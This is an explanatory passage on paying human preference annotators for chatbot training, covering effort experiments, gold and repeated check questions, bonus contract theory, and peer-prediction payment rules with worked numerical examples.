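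DellaVigna and Pope reported in *What Motivates Effort* (2018) that financial incentives worked largely as expected and that even a very low piece rate did not reduce effort. The groups' average scores all fell between 1,200 and 2,300 points. The researchers had asked 208 academic experts to predict the scores, and the experts' average forecast was off by more than 200 points only for the very low pay treatment.

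Pressing keys is useful for studying effort because it requires almost no skill or judgement, so anyone who tries harder scores higher. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show whether an annotator who tries harder will choose the right label.

### When trying harder doesn't help

Ho and colleagues tested a one-dollar accuracy bonus on four tasks. They also checked whether, without a bonus, workers who spent longer on a task did it better.

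| Task | Workers | Each extra minute went with | Effect of the accuracy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1,000 | 0.42 more typos found | 1.3 more typos found |
| Comparing pairs of images | 800 invited | 0.17 more correct answers | more correct answers |
| Copying out handwriting | 220 | no clear change | no clear change |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | no clear change | no clear change |

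The accuracy bonus helped on the two tasks where slower workers were more accurate. On the image task, workers offered the bonus did better than workers guaranteed $1.50, the most the bonus group could earn, so linking pay to accuracy had an effect beyond that of the amount paid.

The bonus did not improve accuracy on the other two tasks, for different reasons. Most of the handwriting was easy to read, and workers without a bonus already copied out 95.2% of the words correctly, so they had little room to improve. The speech was difficult, and workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right. That left plenty of room to improve, but offering a bonus did not help, whether the researchers set the standard for earning it at 80%, 85% or 90%. One of the groups offered a bonus did better than the group without one on 52 of the 97 words and worse on 44, which looks like chance. Ho and colleagues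 suggest that the workers had reached the limit of their ability. Replaying the recording may not help someone who can't make out a word in a strong accent.

With about 100 workers in each group, the speech experiment could have missed a small improvement. The link between time and accuracy is also weaker evidence than the effect of the bonus, because the researchers didn't control how long people took. Skilled workers may be both quick and accurate, which would hide any benefit from taking longer. Still, Camerer and Hogarth's analysis of 74 earlier laboratory studies found a similar pattern, with performance pay improving results on tasks where effort improves them.

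Ho and colleagues recommend running a small trial at a flat rate before paying bonuses, to see whether slower workers do better. Vaughan admits in the tutorial that the researchers were often wrong when they tried to predict on which tasks more effort would improve the work.

### The three kinds of incentive in one formula

The researchers describe a worker who chooses the quality of work, $q$, that gives the best return:

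$$U(q)=p\,\Pr(\text{base}\mid q)+b\,\Pr(\text{bonus}\mid q)-c(q)$$

Here $p$ is the flat rate, $b$ is the bonus and $c(q)$ is the worker's cost of effort for work of quality $q$. The two probabilities are the worker's own estimates of how likely that work is to be accepted and to earn the bonus.

Suppose a worker can skim a task or do it carefully, and would want at least 25 cents more to do it carefully. The table shows how much being careful is worth to this worker under some hypothetical conditions.

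| Conditions | Care raises the chance of acceptance by | Care raises the chance of a bonus by | Value of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50, acceptance guaranteed | 0 points | no bonus | $0.00 |
| $0.50, some risk of rejection | 20 points | no bonus | $0.10 |
| $1.50, some risk of rejection | 20 points | no bonus | $0.30 |
| $0.50 and a $1 bonus | 20 points | 50 points | $0.60 |
| $0.50 and a $1 bonus, but care hardly improves the work | 2 points | 5 points | $0.06 |
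| $0.50, high risk of rejection | 60 points | no bonus | $0.30 |

The worker will be careful in the third, fourth and last cases. In the fifth, the bonus fails because care barely changes the chance of earning it, as with the accented speech. In the last, a bonus would be wasted because the worker is already being careful, expecting careless work to be refused. A requester who tested a bonus on such workers would find no effect and might wrongly conclude that they don't care about money.

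Real workers differ in how they respond to financial incentives. According to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021), Yin and Chen found that very engaged and very unengaged workers hardly reacted to them, while those in the middle improved. Workers must also trust the requester to pay. In the 2023 survey of Mechanical Turk workers, 73% said a bonus would make them try harder, compared with 49.3% for higher regular pay, but some added that this depended on the requester's reputation. The survey recorded only what workers thought they would do.

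### From typos to chatbot answers

No one in these experiments compared chatbot answers. The tasks were short, and the researchers knew the right answers or, in the key-pressing experiment, could count the points. The general finding that money increases effort probably applies to preference annotators too, but how much that effort improves the labels should vary between pairs of responses.

An annotator who spends another minute on a response may well find a wrong treaty date, much as a proofreader finds another typo. Extra time may help less when someone without medical training judges a subtle medical answer, as with transcribing accented speech. When two responses differ only in style, there is no correct label, so a bonus for "accuracy" would reward annotators for guessing what the developer or other annotators prefer.

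Long answers also make carelessness more profitable when annotators earn a fixed amount per comparison. Suppose two responses take 20 minutes to check properly and 2 minutes to skim. The median worker in the 2023 survey wanted at least $12 an hour, and at that rate the 18 minutes saved by skimming are worth $3.60. A $1 bonus that was enough for a short proofreading task would not offset that gain. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, but it doesn't ensure that the annotator spends the time reading.

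Higher pay may improve expert labels most by letting a developer hire different people, such as lawyers to judge legal advice. It may therefore reduce errors that come from limited ability, provided that the developer can tell which applicants have the ability. These experiments were designed to exclude that effect. Ho and colleagues wanted to know how pay changes a given person's work, so they made sure that the groups on different pay contained the same kinds of workers.

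## Hidden test questions, repeated questions and a bonus: a contract for preference annotators

An accuracy bonus requires some way to measure accuracy, and a developer who buys preference labels has no planted typos to count.

The developer can still look for signs that the annotator took care. An expert can label some of the same pairs, or the annotator can unknowingly label some pairs twice. The developer can also hide gold questions, which have known answers, among the ordinary pairs. The researchers who proposed the coin-flip model of effort used it to calculate how well such checks detect guessing and how annotators would respond to a bonus based on them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends this work to gold questions and tests them on 90 people.

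### Checking against an expert

In the coin-flip model, an annotator judges a pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and guesses otherwise. A guess matches the expert's choice half the time. Suppose a share $p$ of careful annotators prefer response A, and the expert chooses A with probability $p_e$. A careful annotator then matches the expert with probability $p\,p_e+(1-p)(1-p_e)$. Combining careful judgements and guesses gives

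$$P(\text{match})=\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2},\qquad c=4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

Over a whole set of checked pairs, the match rate is $(1+\bar c\,\eta)/2$, where $\bar c$ is the average of $c$.

$c$ measures how strongly the expert and the careful annotators favor the same answer. It is 1 when they always make the same choice, and 0 when either the expert or the careful annotators are equally likely to choose either answer. If 90% of careful annotators choose A and the expert has a 90% chance of choosing A, $c$ is 0.64.

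$c$ can also be negative. In one version of the chicken question, only 20% of careful annotators choose A, the correct response. If the expert always chooses A, then $c$ is −0.6. A careful annotator matches the expert 20% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time, so annotators do better on this check by guessing.

Suppose $\bar c$ is 0.2. An annotator who is always careful matches the expert on 60% of pairs, and one who guesses on a fifth of them ($\eta=0.8$) matches on 58%. Detecting a difference of two percentage points takes a great many pairs.

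Real values of $\bar c$ are probably somewhat higher. If careful people agree with each other 72.6% of the time, as InstructGPT's contractors did, $\bar c$ is about 0.45. The 63% agreement in Anthropic's early work would give 0.26. Some of those annotators may have been guessing, so the values for careful people could be higher still.

### Checking against the annotator's own earlier choice

A self-consistency check shows an annotator some pairs a second time and counts how often the two choices match. Even careful people sometimes change their minds. The model represents this by $\delta$ (delta), the probability that a careful annotator nevertheless chooses at random the second time. Half of those random choices will match the earlier one anyway, so a careful annotator contradicts an earlier choice with probability $\delta/2$. The match rate is

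$$P(\text{match})=\frac12+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With $\delta=0.1$, an annotator who is always careful repeats 95% of their choices, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs repeats 86%, a gap of nine points instead of two. The formula assumes that an annotator who judged a pair carefully the first time does so again the second time. If care varies independently between the two occasions, the annotator who guesses repeats only 79% of their choices, which makes the guessing even easier to detect.

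The table roughly estimates how many pairs a developer must check to tell these two annotators apart, with a 5% risk of failing the careful one and a 5% risk of passing the other.

| Check | Match rate, always careful | Match rate, guesses on a fifth | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, $\bar c=0.2$ | 60% | 58% | 6,500 |
| Expert, $\bar c=0.45$ | 72.5% | 68% | 1,100 |
| Self-consistency, $\delta=0.1$ | 95% | 86% | 110 |
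| Self-consistency, $\delta=0.64$ | 68% | 64% | 1,900 |

An expert check can do better than this if the developer knows how divided people are on each pair and gives more weight to the clear ones. The team calculated a best case for four public preference datasets, assuming the developer knew this exactly. On three of them, the check still needed between 100 and 500 pairs per annotator. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, experts would have to redo a large part of the work, and someone would have to check the experts' labels too.

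Repeated pairs are much cheaper than hidden test questions, since each costs only one extra label from the same annotator. They are also fairer to people with unusual tastes. An annotator who prefers short answers when most of the pool prefers long ones will often disagree with an expert from that pool, but can still be perfectly consistent.

However, a self-consistency check is more informative than an expert check only when $1-\delta$ is larger than $\bar c$. The team set $\delta$ to 0.02 in most of its contract simulations and to at most 0.20 in the rest. But when people compared answers to questions they had earlier asked ChatGPT, they repeated only 68% of their choices three days later. If all of them were careful both times, $\delta$ was 0.64, the value in the last row of the table. A self-consistency check would then need more pairs than an expert check with $\bar c=0.45$.

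That study was small. A developer could keep $\delta$ lower by showing the pair again after an hour instead of three days, but annotators may then remember what they clicked. Someone who guessed the first time could repeat the guess and look careful.

### Base pay, a bonus and two constraints

Suppose the developer checks $n$ pairs and pays a base wage $w$, plus a bonus $b$ if the annotator reaches a pass mark. Let $\pi(\eta)$ be the probability of passing, $u$ the value that the annotator places on money, and $C(\eta)$ the cost of the effort. The annotator's expected benefit is

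$$\pi(\eta)\,u(w+b)+\bigl(1-\pi(\eta)\bigr)\,u(w)-C(\eta)$$

The contract must satisfy two constraints. The participation constraint is that this benefit must be at least as large as what the annotator could get by turning down the job. The incentive constraint is that the annotator chooses the $\eta$ that makes the benefit largest, since the developer can't dictate $\eta$.

The model also assumes that annotators are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain £10 to an even chance of £5 or £15. If the developer could observe effort directly, it would set a fixed wage for the desired level of care, just high enough to make the job worth taking. But the developer only sees the result of a noisy check, so a careful annotator will sometimes miss the bonus through bad luck, and the developer has to pay more on average to make up for this risk. This extra pay is the loss from imperfect monitoring.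 More checks reduce the loss, at a rate that depends on the contract.

### Why annotators ease off towards the pass mark

Take a self-consistency check with $\delta=0.1$ and a pass mark of 85% matching choices. The table shows an annotator's chance of earning the bonus.

| Probability of careful judgement (η) | Expected match rate | Chance of bonus, 100 checks | Chance of bonus, 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
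| 1 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 90.5% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.85 | 88% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 68% | 83% |
| 0.7 | 81.5% | 22% | 0.2% |

Under either version, an annotator has little reason to take perfect care, because one with $\eta=0.9$ is almost as likely to pass. With 100 checks, there is a good reason not to go below 0.9, since dropping to 0.85 cuts the chance of a bonus by nine percentage points. With 1,000 checks, the same drop barely changes that chance. More checks protect a careful annotator from bad luck, but they also let the annotator work closer to the pass mark without much risk.

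Liu and colleagues calculated how close. Let $z$ be the annotator's margin above the pass mark, in standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the luck in the result, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. A little extra effort raises the chance of passing by an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt n\,e^{-z^2/2}$$

The annotator stops adding effort when this gain, multiplied by the value of the bonus, equals the cost of the extra effort. That cost doesn't depend on the number of checks. As $n$ grows, $e^{-z^2/2}$ must therefore shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, which makes $z$ about $\sqrt{\log n}$. The chance of failing with a margin of $z$ is roughly proportional to

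$$\frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{z}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

If the annotator's effort stayed the same, the chance of failing would shrink exponentially as the developer added checks. It shrinks much more slowly because the annotator uses the added precision to save effort. The developer can raise the pass mark until the annotator takes the desired amount of care, but the annotator will then keep the same small margin above the new mark. The chance of missing the bonus by bad luck, and the developer's loss, are therefore still of order $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. ("Of order" means that the formula shows how fast the loss shrinks but leaves out a constant factor.)

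Linear pay replaces the pass mark with a fixed amount for every match. Easing off always costs the annotator some money, and luck changes the payment only slightly, instead of deciding the whole bonus. The loss is then of order $1/n$, so going from 100 checks to 1,000 reduces it by a factor of ten, while the loss from a pass/fail bonus falls by a factor of about four. The team also proved that no contract can improve on the $1/n$ rate when annotators can vary their effort continuously.

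The ranking reverses when effort has only a few possible levels. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Monitoring with Rich Data*, proved that the loss from a pass/fail bonus shrinks exponentially in this case, while the loss from linear pay shrinks much more slowly. An annotator who can only be fully careful or guess on a fifth of the pairs cannot ease off slightly. With self-consistency checks and $\delta=0.1$, the developer's loss would halve with roughly every 12 extra checks. With expert checks and $\bar c=0.2$, each halving would take about 840 extra checks.

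This result requires a lenient pass mark. If the bonus is large enough to make full care the better choice, nobody will slack off, so the developer loses no money by setting a mark that a slacker would sometimes pass. Failing careful annotators does cost money, because the developer must compensate them for the risk of missing the bonus. Frick and colleagues cite a survey in which firms that use such bonuses most commonly paid them to at least 75% of workers.

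It isn't obvious which assumption describes annotators better. They can read half of a response, or read everything and skip the fact-checking, which suggests a continuous range of effort. But many people probably have one of a few habits, such as reading both responses or reading only the opening lines. The team accepts that its model converges faster if effort has only a few levels, but argues that continuous effort is more natural for annotation. Restricting effort to a few levels can also lower the developer's best possible result, because the ideal amount of effort may lie between two of them.

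The case for linear pay also assumes that the developer fixes the number of checks in advance. Georgiadis and Szentes (2020), in *Optimal Monitoring Design*, studied an employer who buys evidence about a worker's effort bit by bit, at a constant price. The cheapest policy is to stop buying once the evidence is strong enough in either direction and to pay one of two wages, which amounts to a single bonus. A developer could do something similar by checking a few pairs from everyone and more from annotators whose results are unclear. Liu and colleagues think a pass mark gives the developer clearer control even when the number of checks is fixed, because the annotator's effort will end up close to the mark.

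The choice between the two kinds of pay may matter less than the formulas suggest. In one of the team's simulations, the loss from linear pay was about 0.0123 divided by the number of checks, while the whole arrangement was worth about 0.30 to the developer. With 100 checks, the loss was only about 0.04% of that value. If annotators are indifferent to risk, linear pay causes no loss, however many checks there are. Few people worry about a 50p bonus, so the theory matters most when the bonus is a large part of someone's income. For smaller bonuses, it matters more that the checks measure how carefully annotators work.

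### Choosing gold questions with a reward model

The developer can make an expert check far more informative by choosing pairs with an obvious answer, because $\bar c$ depends on which pairs it checks. If all careful annotators and the expert agree on a pair, $c$ is 1. An annotator who is always careful then gets every such question right, and one who guesses on a fifth of them gets 90% right. The annotator who guesses has less than a 5% chance of answering 29 of these questions without a mistake.

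Liu and colleagues set two requirements for gold questions. The answer must be certain, because if careful people disagree on a question, a wrong answer doesn't show that the annotator guessed. The question must also look like the ordinary ones, or annotators will save their effort for the gold questions.

To find such pairs cheaply, they use a reward model. It scores both responses, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability $\hat p$ that people prefer the first one. The certainty of the pair is

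$$2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

A gap of 1 between the scores gives a certainty of 0.46, and a gap of 5 gives 0.99. The developer ranks the unlabeled pairs by certainty and uses the top ones, ideally a few dozen to a hundred, as gold questions. Because these pairs come from the ordinary work, they don't stand out.

The researchers tested the ranking on six preference datasets. For most of them, the reward model's choice matched the recorded preference in over 90% of the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. This is accurate enough for a shortlist but not for an answer key that decides people's pay, and the researchers suggest that experts filter the list. Their review matters because a reward model can be confidently wrong. If it has learned from annotators who believed the kitchen rule, the chicken question could become a gold question with the wrong answer, and the few annotators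 who know better would lose their bonus.

### What the experiment on Prolific tested

Liu and colleagues recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website that supplies participants for online studies. Each person saw nine pairs of responses and chose the safer response in each pair. Most of the prompts were about harmful or illegal acts, such as smuggling weapons. Two of the nine pairs were tests. For 45 people, the tests were gold questions that the reward model had picked. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, a common way to catch inattentive people in surveys.

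The researchers then compared how accurately people labelled the seven ordinary pairs, depending on whether they had passed both tests.

| Type of test | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed choice | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The experiment offered every annotator the same pay, £1 plus a £0.50 bonus for passing both tests. The results therefore show how well each kind of test separates accurate annotators from inaccurate ones, but they cannot show that the contract made anyone more careful. The best evidence for that is still the randomised trials on Mechanical Turk.

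The evidence is weak even as a test of sorting. The gold questions did better by 4.1 points, but each person labelled only seven ordinary pairs, and by a rough calculation the margin of error on that difference is about ten points either way. Two gold questions are also too few to judge an individual annotator reliably. Someone who guesses on a fifth of the pairs would pass both 81% of the time, and someone who guesses on every pair would pass both 25% of the time.

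The instructed choices may also have sorted people less well because one of them conflicted with the general instructions. Those instructions were to select the safer response, but this test required people to select a response with advice on how to hurt a former partner through social media. A careful annotator might have refused, or assumed that the test instruction was part of the user's prompt.

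### Passing the checks without reading

A bonus also gives annotators a reason to look for shortcuts that the coin-flip model leaves out. An annotator who always picks the longer response makes the same choice every time a pair is repeated, and so scores 100% for self-consistency, while a careful annotator with $\delta=0.1$ scores 95%. Annotators who sincerely believe the kitchen rule about chicken also pass this consistency check.

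A developer can stop some of these shortcuts. If it swaps the order of the two responses when it repeats a pair, an annotator who always clicks the first one will contradict every earlier choice. Gold questions can catch an annotator who always chooses the longer response, which swapping can't do. If the shorter response is correct in half of the gold questions, this annotator will do no better than guessing. The developer has to arrange this balance deliberately, because reward models often favour long answers, and the longer response may win in most of the pairs they are most certain about.

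Another weakness of gold questions is that they are easy. A reward model's predictions are most confident for pairs that need little thought, and an annotator may handle those well but guess when two long medical answers differ in one detail. Even the ordinary pairs in the Prolific experiment were fairly clear, because the researchers had kept only those for which a reward model gave the recorded choice a probability above 90%. The results are therefore weak evidence about difficult comparisons, where a developer has most to gain from a human label. An annotator who copied a chatbot's choices would probably also pass the gold questions, because they are the easiest ones for models.

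The developer could use both gold questions and repeated questions, and choose difficult pairs to repeat. Repetition needs no answer key, so it can catch guessing on pairs that are unsuitable as gold questions. The gold questions would still catch people who follow a fixed rule. But even careful annotators are less consistent on close comparisons, so the developer would need more repeats and a lower pass mark. The two checks together would still miss an annotator who judges the easy pairs well but has a consistent false belief about the hard ones. Catching that person requires difficult gold questions with answers verified by an expert.

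Annotators can also work together to spot test questions. *All That Glitters Is Gold* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2018) showed that a group of workers can exploit the small size of a gold set. The same few questions have to go to many people, so a question that several of them receive is probably a test.

Suppose a project has 10,000 ordinary pairs and 50 gold questions, and each annotator sees a random 90 of the ordinary pairs and 10 of the gold questions. If 20 annotators compare notes, they will find about 47 pairs that at least three of them have seen, and about 40 of these will be gold questions. They can then answer those 47 carefully and rush through the rest.

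*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, later described a working version, a browser plug-in that shares information through an external server. It could still identify gold questions when the employer randomised them or generated them by computer. But in a test with data from a popular crowdsourcing platform, workers who used the system spent more time on the questions it flagged without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work improved. Workers might behave differently if a large bonus depended on the flagged questions alone.

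A reward model makes this attack harder because it can pick new gold questions from every batch of work, so each question needs to go to only a few people. Repeated pairs also offer some protection, because each annotator can get a different set, leaving no common list to share. But an annotator could install software that records their choices and flags repeated pairs.

A developer can also tell annotators which questions are tests. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* describes experiments in which workers knew which questions were gold and received feedback on their answers. The tasks, such as marking objects in images, let workers put in more or less effort. Testing workers both at the start and at regular intervals kept quality higher than doing either alone, and adding warnings and bonuses improved it further. Visible questions can't catch someone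 who is careful only during tests, but they remind people of the standard and show them what they got wrong. For preference pairs, such feedback could clear up a misunderstanding about what "helpful" means, but it could also teach annotators to report the developer's taste instead of their own.

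## Paying annotators by comparison with their peers

A developer can also pay annotators according to how their labels compare with other people's. Economists and computer scientists call such payment rules peer prediction. These rules require neither an answer key, as gold questions do, nor repeated questions, which miss annotators who follow a fixed rule.

### Why simple agreement fails

The simplest rule, output agreement, pays two people whenever they give the same answer. Von Ahn and Dabbish built a computer game on it in 2004, in which two players saw the same image and scored if they typed the same label. The game made collusion harder by pairing strangers and banning some words. But the rule gives people no reason to report knowledge that few others share. Lehmann (2024), who reviews this and more than 25 other payment rules in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*,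 points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx will do better to type "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species.

Paying annotators for agreeing with their peers can give them no reason to read what they label. Suppose annotators mark chatbot responses as safe or dangerous, 90% of the responses are safe, and a careful annotator labels 90% of each type correctly. Two careful annotators with independent errors agree on 82% of the responses. If both answer "safe" every time without reading, they agree on 100% and earn the maximum. Even an annotator whose partner is careful gains nothing by reading, because the partner answers "safe" 82% of the time, so always answering "safe" produces as much agreement as careful work.

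Paying annotators for agreement can go wrong even when nobody plans to cheat. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) considers people whose impressions vary by degree but who can report only "high" or "low". Suppose a developer tells annotators to mark an answer "high" if its quality is slightly above average. In one of the paper's examples, someone whose impression is just above that bar should expect a partner's impression to be above it only 48% of the time, so "low" pays better. Once the borderline annotators switch to "low", the bar has in effect moved up. The people just above the new bar then have the same reason to switch, and this continues until everyone answers "low" to everything.

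### Subtracting the agreement that needs no reading

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a fix that *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explains and extends. Each annotator labels several items. They earn a point for agreeing with a partner on an item they both labelled, and lose a point if their label on a second item matches the partner's label on a third. Labels on two unrelated items can match only by chance, so the penalty cancels the points annotators would earn by agreeing without reading the items.

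The table applies this to the safe and dangerous responses.

| What the two annotators do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work carefully | 82% | 70.5% | 0.115 |
| Both always answer "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One works carefully, the other always answers "safe" | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Both flip coins | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The last column is the numerator of Cohen's kappa, and like kappa it shrinks when nearly all items belong in one category. If careful work costs an annotator 5 cents more per item than guessing, a point must be worth at least 44 cents here to make up the difference. Luck also has a large effect on the total score in a small batch, since each item scores plus one, zero or minus one.

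The rule works with as few as two annotators and three items, as long as the items look alike beforehand and nobody knows which ones count towards the penalty. Annotators who all swapped the two labels would earn as much as honest ones. Shnayder and colleagues see little practical danger in this, because swapping takes coordination and doesn't raise anyone's pay.

Frongillo and colleagues find that this rule also resists the drift towards a single answer. But in many cases the threshold between "high" and "low" ends up depending on the data, so the developer can't choose how strict the annotators should be. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for three grades and converting them to two afterwards.

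### Forecasts, truth serums and neighbouring grades

The original peer-prediction method (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) treats each label as a forecast of another annotator's label. In the example above, an annotator who sees a dangerous response should expect a careful peer to say "dangerous" 50% of the time, and one who sees a safe response should expect it 11% of the time. The developer calculates these forecasts and pays for their accuracy, for example one point minus the squared error. If the other annotators are careful and honest, an annotator earns the most by being honest too, an average of 0.87 points. But the developer has to know in advance how common dangerous responses are and how accurate annotators are. Annotators can also earn more, 0.99 points each, if they all answer "safe" every time.

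Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) avoids the need for that knowledge by asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, which can reward a minority that knows better. Suppose 20% of annotators know that thawed chicken can be refrozen and expect 20% of people to say so, while the other 80% believe the kitchen rule that it can't and expect only 5% to say it can. The average prediction is 8%, so the correct answer is more common than predicted and scores well. According to *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), Prelec and Seung used the method in 2006 to infer correct answers even when most people were wrong. The original version needs a large group, though later ones work with two or three people. The method takes more of each annotator's time, and it too has equilibria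 (situations in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone) where people misreport and earn at least as much as honest people would.

Dasgupta and Ghosh designed their rule for two labels, and it can fail when there are more. When one person gives an essay the lowest of five grades, a second person becomes more likely to give it the lowest grade or the one above, so two graders can earn more by agreeing to report both grades as one. Shnayder and colleagues checked 325,523 student assessments on 104 questions from online courses. The condition that makes the simple rule safe held for about a third of the questions with three grades and for none with more. Their correlated-agreement mechanism counts two labels as a match whenever one makes the other more likely, so neighbouring grades match and merging them gains nothing. On NVIDIA's scale from −3 to 3, "slightly better" and "better" would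 probably match. Under this mechanism, no strategy earns more than honesty, and answering without looking earns strictly less. However, it may not reward a grader for distinguishing between two labels that it treats alike.

### Three comparisons for one payment

Preference pairs don't fit these rules well, because the comparisons are related. If people prefer response A to C and C to B, they will probably prefer A to B. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this relationship in a payment rule that needs only one comparison from each annotator.

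Take the chicken question again. Response A is the short, correct yes, and Response B is the long, mistaken no. Response C is correct too, but buries its yes under three paragraphs about bacteria. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Chloe compares C with A. Write $s_i=1$ if Ana prefers A and −1 if she prefers B. For Ben ($s_j$) and Chloe ($s_k$), 1 means that they prefer C. Ana's payment is

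$$s_is_j-s_is_k$$

The first term rewards her for matching Ben, and the second penalises her for matching Chloe. Response C is a common point of comparison for A and B. If A is better than B, C should do better against B than against A.

| Ben prefers | Chloe prefers | Ana's points if she reports A | Ana's points if she reports B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | 2 | −2 |
| C over B | C over A | 0 | 0 |
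| B over C | A over C | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | C over A | −2 | 2 |

In the last row, reporting A would create a loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The rule in effect pays Ana for an answer that is consistent with the other two. Adding two points to all payments would keep any of them from being negative.

Suppose the reward scores of A, C and B are 2, 1 and 0. By the Bradley–Terry formula, Ben chooses C over B 73% of the time, and Chloe chooses C over A 27% of the time. Ana can then expect 0.92 points for reporting A, −0.92 for reporting B, and 0 for flipping a coin.

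The strength of the incentive depends on the choice of the third response, C. If C were far better than the other two, with a score of 5, Ben and Chloe would nearly always choose it, and Ana's expected gain from reporting A would fall to 0.08 points. A developer should therefore pick a third response similar in quality to the other two.

The proof relies on an assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. If most people prefer A to C and most prefer C to B, then the majority preferring A to B must be larger than both of those majorities. For example, if 60% prefer A to C and 70% prefer C to B, more than 70% must prefer A to B. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this assumption. Chen and colleagues also assume that annotators have no reason to favour either response before reading them, and that all annotators' judgements come from the same distribution.

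Under these assumptions, Ana does best by being honest if Ben and Chloe are honest. If all three use the same strategy of ignoring the content, they earn zero on average. The proof doesn't rule out better-paid arrangements in which annotators follow different strategies, but those would require complicated coordination.

The assumption of a common pool fails when annotators' tastes differ. Suppose Ana likes short answers, while Ben and Chloe like long ones. Answer C is longer than A but shorter than B, so Ben prefers B to C and Chloe prefers C to A, as in the last row of the table. Ana loses two points by reporting her real preference and would gain two by lying. Chen and colleagues give a similar example with buyers of new and established phone technology, and say that the rule suits questions with widely shared rankings better than political ones. An annotator who knows that chicken can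 be refrozen would have the same problem among colleagues who believe it can't, because this rule, unlike the truth serum, rewards a shared mistake.

The method also needs at least three responses to each prompt. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine per prompt, so their rankings would have supplied the comparisons it needs. Other projects would have to buy more labels, up to six times as many under Chen and colleagues' general construction.

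They tested the rule on existing data, without paying anyone. The first test used 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The researchers calculated what each person would have earned over 100 random sets of three comparisons. More than 75% would have received a positive payment for their real rankings, compared with about 50% if everyone had answered at random. People who answered at random while the rest stayed honest also did worse. But to make the data fit the assumptions, the researchers had chosen people who were similar to each other. They were women aged 30 to 49 who mostly grew up in the same part of Japan and took over five minutes to rank the sushi.

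The second test used 1,892 members of the music site Last.fm. It applied a version of the rule for social networks, which rewards agreement with a friend and penalises agreement with a stranger. When asked whether they listened to Lady Gaga, which 32% did, members would have earned 0.37 points on average for answering truthfully and almost nothing for answering at random. Both tests indicate that honest answers would have earned more, but they could not show whether people would have noticed this and answered honestly.

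### Agreement between whole rankings

Paying annotators for simple agreement may still work when they rank responses. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) give an annotator one point for each pair of responses that a peer put in the same order and subtract one for each pair in the opposite order. If Ana ranks three responses A, C, B and Ben ranks them A, B, C, they agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so Ana earns one point.

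This avoids the problem with "safe" because neither answer is more common than the other if the developer shuffles the responses: the first one is better half the time. An annotator who finds A better than B then has reason to think a peer is more likely to agree than disagree. This is the central assumption, and several standard models of ranking satisfy it, even when some annotators are more accurate than others.

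If the other annotators are honest, an honest ranking gives an annotator at least as good a chance of reaching any given payment as a dishonest one would, which is a stronger guarantee than one about average pay. So honesty is still the best choice for annotators who dislike risk, and when the developer pays a bonus only to annotators whose points reach a pass mark.

Annotators could still all submit the same fixed order. To prevent this, the 2026 paper recommends shuffling the responses separately for each annotator and rephrasing them. In a test with the sushi data, the payment fell steadily as the researchers scrambled a person's ranking with more random swaps. At some payment levels in these data, though, honesty didn't give the better chance of earning that much.

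Shuffling doesn't prevent all coordination. According to the 2026 paper, the rule works less well when people can coordinate on "cheap signals", which take little effort to notice. Its example is reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions instead of by quality. For chatbot responses, the obvious cheap signal is length. Annotators who all prefer the longer response agree on every pair, so they earn the maximum payment.

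The three-comparison rule has the same weakness, because rankings by length never form a loop. If all annotators judge by length, each earns 0.67 points, averaged over the three ways of assigning the pairs, while careful annotators with the scores of 2, 1 and 0 used above earn 0.33. A single annotator who judges by length among careful colleagues earns zero points on average if length is unrelated to quality. But the two are often related, because careful people may prefer longer answers too.

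### What people do when peers determine their pay

Gao and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment on how people choose among the equilibria of a peer-prediction rule. After passing a quiz on the rules, 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers played a game based on a story about children collecting sweets on Halloween. A group of children visits one of two houses, chosen at random. M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one house and 70% at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives a sweet, and a clown then asks what it was and pays according to everyone's claims. In the peer-paid versions, groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds together. They could see a summary of earlier claims but could not talk. Each player earned a dollar plus their average reward from the game.

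| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, with more for "M&M's" | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46% all claimed M&M's |
| Agreement, with equal pay for both | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% all claimed gummy bears |
| Identical claims not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | none all honest |
| Identical claims badly paid | $0.50 | $0.15 | none all honest |
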